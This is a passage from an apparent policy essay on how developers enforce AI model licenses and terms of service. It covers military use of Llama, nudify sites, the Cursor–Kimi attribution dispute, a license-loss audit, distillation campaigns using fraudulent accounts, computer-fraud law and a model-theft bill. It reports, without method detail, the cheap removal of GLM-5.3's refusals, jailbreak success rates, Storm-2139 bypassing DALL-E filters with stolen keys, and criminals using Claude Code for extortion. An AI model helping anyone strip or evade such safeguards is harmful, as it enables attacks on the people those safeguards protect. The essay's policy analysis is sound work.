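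A Meta official told Reuters that any use of Meta's models by the Chinese army was unauthorized and broke the company's acceptable use policy, which bans military uses. Meta also played down the importance of a single, outdated model, given how heavily China was investing in its own. Meta is not known to have taken legal action. A lawsuit would have achieved little, because an American court has no practical power to stop a Chinese military academy from using its copy. The contract claim was also uncertain, because both the leaked first Llama and Llama 2 came in a 13-billion-parameter size, and researchers who got their copy from a torrent may never have accepted any terms.

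Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defense agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama despite the ban. On the same day Scale AI, which sells AI services to the military, announced a version called Defense Llama. The timing suggests that American contractors had felt they needed Meta's permission, in which case the ban restrained them more than it restrained the Chinese army.

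### Sexual images and a suit under public law

The license for Stable Diffusion forbids breaking the law, harassing people and exploiting minors. Users retrained the model on pornography anyway, and "nudify" websites began using such models to turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nudes. No developer is publicly known to have sued such a site for breaking a model license.

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 of the most popular sites, which had attracted more than 200 million visits in six months. He used California's unfair competition law, which lets government lawyers sue over business practices that violate other laws, including those on deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse images. The city did not have to own the weights, show that the operators had accepted a license, or prove a loss of its own. By June 2025, Chiu's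 office had announced that ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. One operator had also agreed to an injunction and a $100,000 penalty.

The suit made the images harder for casual users to get, which matters when the user is a teenager with a classmate's photograph, but it did nothing about the models. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate particular people, nearly all of them women. Users had downloaded these models close to 15 million times.

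### Kimi inside Cursor

The most prominent dispute of 2026 was about credit rather than safety. In March, Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. K2.5 has a similar branding rule to the earlier Kimi K2. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, by the blogger cozypet, quotes the clause, which requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its interface. Anysphere had announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue exceeded $1 billion, or about $83 million a month.

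VentureBeat reports that a developer known as Fynn exposed the omission within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through his own server and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5" in a request. Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model, and it quickly blocked it again. According to VibecodeHQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot's head of pretraining then posted that Composer 2 split text into tokens exactly as Kimi did, and asked why Cursor was neither respecting the license nor paying.

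Cursor admitted the connection. One of its executives said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026)). A co-founder said it was a mistake not to have named the base model and promised to do so next time. Moonshot was friendlier in its official post than its engineer had been. It congratulated Cursor and confirmed that the company had used Kimi through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses. There was no known lawsuit. It remains unclear whether the partnership excused Cursor from displaying Kimi's name.

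Moonshot got public credit without going to court, so its license was of some use. But the discovery depended on Cursor leaving a revealing name in its traffic, and on outsiders wanting to examine Cursor's well-known product. If a company had used Kimi on its internal servers for something the license forbade, outsiders would have had no traffic to intercept.

### How license terms get lost

A restriction can reach later users only if the license is passed on with the model. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked how often that happens. They started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, kept those that users had shown some interest in, and traced the datasets behind them. They then searched GitHub for applications whose code loaded the models. This gave them 124,278 supply chains, each leading from a dataset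 through a model to an application.

The main test covered the 28,724 chains in which all three parts were labeled with a common permissive license (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). Anyone who redistributes a work under these licenses must keep the license text and the copyright notices. The researchers used a scanning program to look for both, and counted the license text as present if at least 90 percent of it matched.

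| | Number checked | Full license text | Text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Well-known publishers did no better. Jewitt and colleagues looked at 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organizations on Hugging Face and found both items in only seven. They suspect the websites' design is partly responsible. GitHub users usually put a license file at the top of a project, while Hugging Face users pick a license from a list of labels and often never add the license text. In the study, 907 applications depend on one small language model that is labeled Apache but lacks the text.

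The researchers then traced how applications used the few models that had complete documents. Of 2,104 uses, only 121, or 5.75 percent, kept the copyright notice. Some of the other uses may not have broken the license. An application that downloads a model from Hugging Face when it runs does not redistribute the weights, though its users still never see the notice.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that a missing license text could leave a work under ordinary copyright, so that only its author may use it. This risk seems small for model weights, because they may not be protected by copyright and a developer that labeled its own model "MIT" would struggle to sue someone who relied on that label.

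A missing license file is a larger problem for developers who want to restrict use. A ban on malware, like a copyright notice, is normally in a file that each person has to copy along with the weights. If someone leaves that file out, the developer's contract claim against the next user probably fails. The audit did not cover licenses with use restrictions, however, and developers who write such licenses may take more care to include them.

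The audit also covers only the best-documented part of Hugging Face. Of all models there, 7.1 percent have documentation listing their training datasets, and 29.6 percent have documentation naming a model they were built from. Some models with no named parent were not built from another model, but a developer looking for unlabeled descendants of its own model has little information to help find them.

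### Tools for detecting breaches

McDuff and colleagues argue that developers now need tools to track whether people obey their licenses. Open-source projects find violations by scanning code, reviewing it by hand and collecting reports from the public. A scanner may detect that a product contains a restricted model, but it is much worse at detecting how people use the product, because a hospital and a stalker might run the same face-recognition code.

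They suggest two technical aids, fingerprints and watermarks. A fingerprint is a hidden pattern in a model, such as an unusual answer to a secret prompt, that ideally survives fine-tuning and identifies the original. A watermark marks the model's outputs. They also want a public forum where people can report violations, since a university group that gives away a model cannot afford investigators. They fear that without such tools, people will become cynical about the licenses and break them more often.

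Fingerprints would suit disputes like Cursor's, where the product is public and the question is which model it uses. They help only if the developer can query the suspect model, which it can't do if a criminal runs the model privately. Watermarks can expose a model through its outputs, but someone who controls the weights can often switch the watermark off or train it away. McDuff and colleagues mention that a developer could instead make the model perform badly at forbidden tasks before releasing it. That would work without a lawsuit as long as nobody restored the missing ability.

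### What developers cannot see or take back

*Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November 20, 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, examines how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. It is more about dependence on China than license violations, but it shows how little outsiders can learn about the use of downloaded weights. The committees needed document requests and briefings to find out which models Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere were running.

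Airbnb was using customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One helped run an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one (Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)). The committees did not accuse them of breaking any law, and both companies used the models openly for useful commercial purposes. A criminal's use would be even harder to discover, because the prompts and answers stay on the criminal's own machine.

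Recalling the weights is also impossible in practice. The committees compare open-weight models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove from American telephone networks. Officials could locate a radio on a tower, but a model is harder to trace because people can copy, alter and rename it, then build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

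Removing a model's safeguards is cheap compared with building the model. The committees focused on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to Bot Mutiny, the report estimated the cost of reducing the model's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent at $4,400, which a ransomware gang could easily afford.

Many attackers wouldn't need to change the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models, though Anthropic sells a competing product and so has an interest in the comparison. Its more basic advantage is that it can fix a weakness in a hosted model for every user at once, while Z.ai can publish a safer version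 of GLM-5.3 but can't make anyone install it.

### Substitutes for a restricted model

GLM-5.3 also undercut restrictions on other models. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities. The House Homeland Security Committee relied on this finding when it warned that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to lag safely behind American ones.

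Other evaluations broadly support the finding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch's measure combines several tests, so a comparison of exploit-building alone could give a different result.

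A restriction on one model therefore loses most of its value once attackers can get an equally good model without it. The harm it prevents is roughly

s × h × t,

where s is the share of would-be attackers it stops, h is the harm per month that the model would otherwise add, and t is the number of months until attackers have a substitute.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model would add 20 serious cyberattacks a month and that a substitute appears after five months. Keeping the weights private and checking users might stop 90 percent of these attacks, which would prevent 90 over the five months (0.9 × 20 × 5). Publishing the weights with a ban on hacking might deter 5 percent, which would prevent five. If an equally capable model without restrictions is already available, the delay before a substitute appears is zero, so neither measure prevents any attacks.

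Even a short head start can help defenders a lot. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. A license on published weights could not have given them this head start, because attackers would have received the model on the same day.

Leading developers could also lengthen the delay by all withholding their most dangerous models, since attackers would then have to wait for a weaker company to catch up. But a single unrestricted release would end that wait. License terms on American open-weight models have become especially ineffective because better substitutes exist. The House report cites a ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the leading repository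 over the previous year.

The Chinese army's use of Llama shows how quickly a ban can become irrelevant. Less than a year after the ChatBIT report, Reuters found DeepSeek's models mentioned in a dozen of the army's procurement notices from that year. Even if Meta had enforced its ban perfectly, the army would have lost little, because it could have used DeepSeek's models instead.

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a free Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek has released its main models under the MIT license since early 2025, so the license probably didn't restrict how the attacker could use the model. Bank hacking was already a crime, and a stricter license on some other model would not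 have helped.

### Where license terms do change behavior

MacCarthy expects ordinary businesses to avoid a banned model even if it survives underground. Supporters of use restrictions can similarly argue that license terms may keep harmful uses out of ordinary products, even though a determined attacker ignores them.

There is some evidence for this. GitHub disabled 403 repositories after a single email, and Heretic's developers removed their Llama models without a court order. American defense contractors announced their Llama products only after Meta had given permission. Cursor obtained Kimi through a host that had a commercial agreement with Moonshot. DoorDash tracks which model families it has authorized, and it told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one that it had built into a larger system could take up to six months.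 A company in that position could comply if a developer withdrew its license, though switching would take some effort.

Developers also have more influence over large models than over small ones, because few people can run the largest ones at home. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Most customers will instead pay a hosting company, which would put its business at risk by breaking the developer's terms.

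The evidence is limited, though, because almost all of it concerns copying, credit or a public dispute with a large company, and none of it measures whether a ban on weapons or malware reduced misuse. Big companies also don't reliably follow even easy terms. Cursor failed to mention Kimi, and most of the prominent organizations in Jewitt and colleagues' audit had left out a license text that they could have added in a minute. Companies seem to comply best when someone is likely to notice and compliance costs little. They would probably be less likely to obey a ban on a profitable use, such as selling surveillance tools to a government.

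Hosting platforms may also remove models for reasons unrelated to the license. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, citing new laws on deepfakes and under pressure from payment companies. The ban probably reduced casual misuse on the site more than years of license terms had, and Civitai could impose it without any developer's permission.

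Cloud companies have less opportunity to enforce a license when they only rent out computing power. A company that offers a model as a service knows which model it is running and can read the license terms, but one that rents bare servers normally does not inspect the files its customers load onto them. A criminal with an altered copy of GLM-5.3 can rent such a server under a false name, use it for a few days and move on.

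## Enforcing terms of service on hosted models

The developer of a hosted model can watch for breaches of its terms as they happen and close the offender's account without first proving the breach in court. A user who thinks the developer was wrong has to sue, and bears the cost and delay of doing so.

Most of the legal doubts about licenses matter much less for hosted models. A developer can refuse service without holding a copyright, and preemption comes up only when somebody asks a court to enforce the terms. The terms mainly protect the developer from complaints by its own customers. For example, if the developer cuts off a company that has paid for a year's access, it can point to the clause that allows this.

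### What the terms forbid

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to develop weapons or malware with their models or to train competing models on the outputs. Neither offers its own service in China. OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional ban to companies more than half owned by firms from excluded countries, so a Chinese company can't get access just by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

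A developer needs different evidence to enforce each ban. One conversation may be enough to show that a user is writing ransomware. Distillation shows up only as a pattern across many conversations, because a question about data analysis looks the same whether a student or a rival's engineer asks it. To enforce a regional ban, the developer has to know where a customer is based and who owns it, which the prompts may not reveal.

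### Account bans and people who come back

Developers screen conversations using classifiers, programs trained to recognize signs of misuse. Their staff investigate accounts that the classifiers flag, and the developers describe some of the results in threat reports. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began publishing such reports in February 2024.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal then used Claude to help write ransom demands, some for more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and built a classifier to catch similar attacks. That November it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty companies and government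 agencies and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, and warned the victims. In both cases the bans came after the first attacks had succeeded, though they probably prevented later ones.

Some users expect to be banned and abandon each account after brief use, so closing it has no effect on them. OpenAI's June 2025 report described a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation to make one small improvement to his code, and then abandoned it.

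These reports do not show how often bans work, because a developer can count only the offenders it catches, and someone who returns under a new name looks like a new customer. Offenders at least lose time when they are banned. Developers could ban users more readily, but Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that many ways of clamping down on misuse would probably flag legitimate customers too (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

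### The distillation campaigns

The best-documented breaches of a hosted model's terms concern distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In a June 10 letter to two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, it accused a fourth, Alibaba, of "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

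| Company | Accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | (as above) |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | (as above) |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

The Alibaba campaign ran from April 22 to June 5, according to Euronext. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over those 45 days, or 26 a day, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. A limit on each account's use that was low enough to stop the campaign would therefore also have annoyed many ordinary customers.

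Anthropic found the earlier campaigns by looking across accounts. One example in its post is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anyone might send that once, but Anthropic saw hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It then traced the accounts to companies through internet addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic says it has high confidence in these findings, but outsiders cannot check them because it did not publish the underlying records.

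Moonshot and MiniMax mostly sought examples from Claude of coding and of using software tools over many steps. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme so that it could use the grades to train its own model. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and, for politically sensitive questions, to suggest replies that Chinese censors would accept.

Bans alone did not stop any of these distillation campaigns. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers with many accounts under false names. Resellers replaced closed accounts within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected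 nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, much faster than any court could have ruled on a complaint.

Other American developers have reported the same problem. In a February letter to a House committee, OpenAI said it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Google has described attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

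Alibaba did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the June letter. The fullest answer has come from the Chinese government, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, that Chinese companies' progress came from years of basic research, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson did not address Anthropic's figures or the fraudulent accounts. The countercharge is also weaker where the Chinese model has a permissive license, because training on its outputs then usually breaches no agreement.

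### Why the labs have not sued

Anthropic took its complaint about Alibaba to lawmakers instead of taking immediate legal action, as UC Today's *Anthropic Seeks US Action Over Alibaba’s Alleged AI Distillation Campaign* noted in June. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not publicly known to have sued any Chinese company for distilling their models.

Suing over distillation would be difficult. The labs have no known patents that cover it, and a trade secret claim over answers they sell to the public is doubtful. A breach of contract claim against the distillers is stronger, but the person who clicked "I agree" may have been a reseller using an invented name. Even a lab that proved its losses and won would probably have to collect the money in China. A lawsuit could also hurt the lab, because the defendant would ask to see how the lab detects distillation and might ask how it trained its own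 models.

### Breaking terms and breaking in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) avoids several of these difficulties because the victim does not have to own a copyright in the information obtained or show that the intruder accepted a contract. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. A victim can generally sue if the offense cost it at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating.

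But the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that his department allowed him to use only for police work. The Court ruled that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to see the record, whatever his reason for looking at it. The Court observed that, on the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy would be a criminal.

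A ban on training competitors is also a rule about purpose, because a customer who saves Claude's answers to train another model sees only what its account entitles it to see. Sokhansanj concludes that breaking terms of service is unlikely to be enough on its own for liability under the Act. The same is probably true of most bans on misuse. A customer who asks a model for help with ransomware breaks the terms, and perhaps several criminal laws, but has not necessarily broken into the developer's computer.

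Evading a ban is different from breaking the terms of service, because the developer has withdrawn its permission. The clearest precedent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that let people manage several social networks at once, and it collected data from Facebook with its users' consent. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter, then blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit said that breaking Facebook's terms would not have been enough for liability, but that Power acted without authorization once it had received the letter.

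Sokhansanj also cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the defendants entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get protected records. The Second Circuit upheld their convictions under the Act. Sokhansanj thinks that false accounts, misrepresented credentials and other ways of evading a cutoff could similarly expose distillers to civil claims or even prosecution.

Neither case quite fits distillation. The defendants in *Cuomo* posed as real people to see records meant for those people, while a distiller invents a customer and receives answers to its own questions. In *Power Ventures*, Power had received a letter addressed to it by name, but a distiller that buys access from a reseller may never have had even an account for the developer to close. A developer that wants to rely on *Power Ventures* could strengthen its case by telling the company it suspects, in writing,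 that neither the company nor anyone acting for it may use the service, so that the company can't later claim it didn't know.

Under *Van Buren*, the test is whether a "gate" to the information was up or down, but the Supreme Court declined to decide whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can. That question matters for regional bans, because a Chinese user who falsely claims to live in Singapore breaks a contractual rule about who may use the service at all. Such a rule is closer to a gate than a rule about the purpose of use. A developer that checks identity documents would have a stronger case than one that only asks customers to name their country.

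A developer with a good claim under the Act may still be unable to enforce it. Just Security considers the Act more directly suited to distillation than trade secret law, but notes that American prosecutors would struggle to enforce indictments against people in China. Resellers may be easier to reach if they have staff, servers or bank accounts in countries that cooperate with the United States.

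### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Microsoft did go to court over abuse of hosted models. It sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and in December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a model) stolen from its customers, and had built software that generated images with OpenAI's DALL-E and bypassed its filters. According to Microsoft, they then sold access to others, who made sexual images, including fake ones of celebrities. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

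Microsoft sued under the CFAA, the DMCA, trademark law and the federal racketeering statute, and added state-law claims for trespass and interference with its contracts. These claims did not depend mainly on its terms of service. The CFAA claim was much stronger than one against an ordinary distiller would be, because the group used stolen keys to get into customers' accounts without their permission.

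The court issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, and let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft used the seizure to gather evidence. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more people in the United States but was withholding their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Some members of the group responded to the suit by emailing Microsoft to blame others, and people in the group's chat channels posted personal information about the company's lawyers.

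A court order could do this much because the group depended on a website that the court had power over, even though the people running it were abroad. The suit also gave Microsoft information it could not have obtained by closing accounts. But Microsoft still had to block the stolen keys and strengthen its safeguards itself, and a Virginia court's order has little direct effect on a programmer in Iran. The same approach would be harder to use against a company that distills models through thousands of accounts on several cloud services, because there is no single website to seize.

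### The White House memorandum

The federal government has begun to help developers enforce their terms. On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The administration promised to share information about the attackers with American companies, help them coordinate their defenses, and develop best practices with them. It also said it would "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

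The memorandum did not itself impose any consequences on the distillers, as Just Security acknowledged. It also accepts that distillation has legitimate uses, including in making open-weight models. IAPS, the think tank that published *AI Distillation Attacks*, wanted the memorandum to go further by naming the legal powers the government would use and treating access to advanced chips as part of the problem. In September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly warned about the distillers' tactics, calling them "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

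Account bans could be more effective if developers told one another whom they had banned, because a distiller that Anthropic catches can turn to OpenAI or Google. Just Security reports that the companies have shared little about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors tell one another. It proposes that the antitrust agencies issue guidance like their 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. Sokhansanj also supports limited protection from antitrust law, although he opposes most of the stronger measures.

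It is doubtful that existing export controls can be used to punish distillation. Kevin Wolf, who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model". Mayer Brown raised a similar doubt about the government's June order restricting access to Mythos and Fable.

### How a company's terms could become federal law

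H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would go much further than the memorandum. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later.

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another AI model. The attacker must also do at least one of the following:

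- get around access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model

The government would have 180 days to identify foreign attackers and the resellers that help them. It would publish a list of attackers. Officials would vote on whether to add attackers it identified later to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The president could also freeze attackers' American assets.

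The bill would solve several problems that developers face in court. A developer would not need to own a copyright or a trade secret, because the bill counts anyone with sufficient contractual rights over access to a model as the model's "owner". A company could face sanctions without having signed anything, and the government would pay for enforcement. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that it would also close a loophole in the controls on AI chips, because Chinese companies can distill American models instead of training their own.

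But the third item on the list lets a private company write part of the rule. Michelle Lopes Maldonado supports the bill overall but objects to this in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, because terms of service vary between companies, change often, and forbid many things that pose little security risk. She wants Congress to punish intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and argues that sanctions "should not hinge on violating a company's terms of service". She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name it lists, and to explicitly protect academic research and security testing.

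The bill's definition of an attacker strengthens her objection. Besides companies in China and Russia, an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person or organization that conducts a model extraction attack. A French university that used its own name, paid its bills and trained a small research model on Claude's answers could qualify if Anthropic's terms forbade this. The government would probably not sanction the university, since sanctions are optional, but the university could not be sure. The bill would not cover an American company that did the same thing.

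Congress could remove the third item, and the bill would still largely serve its main purpose. Every campaign that Anthropic has reported involved fraudulent accounts, so the first two items would cover them. A foreign company that distilled a model under its real name would escape sanctions, but the developer could close the company's account.

The bill would not directly help enforce the bans on dangerous uses. It covers people who train another model, so a hacker who uses Claude to attack a hospital would not be a "model extraction" attacker. Lawmakers have moved first to protect the ban on competition, as Henderson and Lemley expected companies to do. The bill's supporters can answer that competition and dangerous use are connected, because a distilled model may have the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards.

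Sanctions may also deter less than their supporters hope. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but in August 2026 it still published GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model for hacking at the time. Just Security proposes starting with the Entity List and imposing stronger sanctions if the companies persist, but acknowledges that Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad and that listed companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks.

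The bill was not law as of early December 2026. In June, Huizenga tried to add it to the annual defense bill by offering the whole text as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). In mid-November, Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). Congressional leaders have since agreed to add three bills on chip exports to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It was unclear whether they would also add the distillation bill. A separate bipartisan proposal would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on resisting distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

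### How much distillation matters

Supporters of these measures assume that distillation has helped Chinese developers a great deal. Anthropic says their rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress depends on such capabilities.

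Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows this. He notes that DeepSeek had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did, yet it makes some of China's most powerful models. Its use of Claude may have been closer to ordinary industry practice. He also cites Nathan Lambert, an American researcher of open models, who says distillation helps people train smaller models, which are often open. If so, a broad crackdown could hurt American developers of open models as well as Chinese companies. Toner told the Senate that distillation could not steal a whole model and was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She thought their own innovation and other forms of theft were at least as important.

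However, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek's 150,000 would add little to the trillions of tokens used in a large model's initial training, but developers use far fewer examples in the later stages, when a model learns to reason and follow instructions. DeepSeek reported fine-tuning its R1 model on about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones would equal almost a fifth of that number. Grades from a stronger model can also improve training without appearing in the training data. Sokhansanj is right that the public figures don't show a large benefit, but they don't rule one out.

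Anthropic has the best evidence about the campaigns, but it also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) offers more independent evidence. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found Chinese organizations using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways. This shows that the practice is spreading, but not how much it improves the resulting models.

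Sokhansanj wants the government's AI testing center to study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether safeguards survive it, and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same capabilities. These questions are more relevant to safety than whether distillation helps China compete, and it makes sense to study them before Congress creates new rights. But waiting for the answers is also risky, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

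### The charge of hypocrisy

American labs trained their models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Just Security reports that after Anthropic's February post, Elon Musk accused the company of "stealing training data at massive scale". But according to Sokhansanj, Musk acknowledged while testifying in his case against Sam Altman that his own company, xAI, had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and said that AI companies generally distill one another's models. China's Ministry of Commerce has also accused the United States of a double standard.

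Just Security replies that the distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that authors can sue American labs in American courts. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Just Security adds that the US government has its own interest in keeping advanced capabilities from the Chinese military, whatever the labs did to build them.

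That reply justifies acting against fraud and transfers to a hostile military. It is a much weaker justification for a general right to stop people from learning from a model's answers, which labs claim when they ban customers from training competing models. Sokhansanj thinks such a right would concentrate power in a few companies that had themselves learned freely from everyone else. A lab that trains on public web pages can consistently object to false accounts, but it is harder for the lab to object to an honest customer who trains on answers they paid for.

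### Safeguards and a late Chinese model

Developers have made their models harder to distill. Anthropic detects suspicious accounts, and said in February that it was also working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. Developers can also withhold a model's full reasoning, and as of July Sokhansanj had seen no evidence that distillers were obtaining all of it.

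These safeguards seem to be having some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on November 26 that Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One unnamed person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai did not immediately comment.

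The same article describes a new Commerce Department rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad. The rule could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027, and Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely. But the rule took effect only on November 19, so it probably does not explain why the model was already behind schedule. A model that large could also be late for ordinary technical reasons, and a single anonymous account is not enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

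If the account is right, technical safeguards delayed a Chinese model when no known lawsuit had done so. Safeguards work even if the developer never learns the distiller's name or country, and they take effect before the distiller has its training data. The law has still helped in two ways that don't require a court to decide who owns a model's answers. Terms of service let developers degrade or cut off a suspicious customer's access without breaking a promise to that customer, and the chip rule applies to Chinese companies that would ignore an American judgment.

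Safeguards also have to keep improving, because distillers adapt and can choose among several American models. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which started from a 750-billion-parameter model that the company already had. Z.ai credits a redesign for performance that it says equals that of models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the safeguards may have delayed GLM-5.5 much more than they delayed its capabilities.

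## Negotiated access contracts and governments as customers

Distillers could open tens of thousands of Claude accounts because almost anyone can become a customer of a hosted model. For its most dangerous models, a developer can instead choose its customers in advance. Under a negotiated access contract, the developer checks who an organization is and why it wants a restricted model before granting access. The organization also signs terms on using, protecting and sharing the model.

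### Known customers

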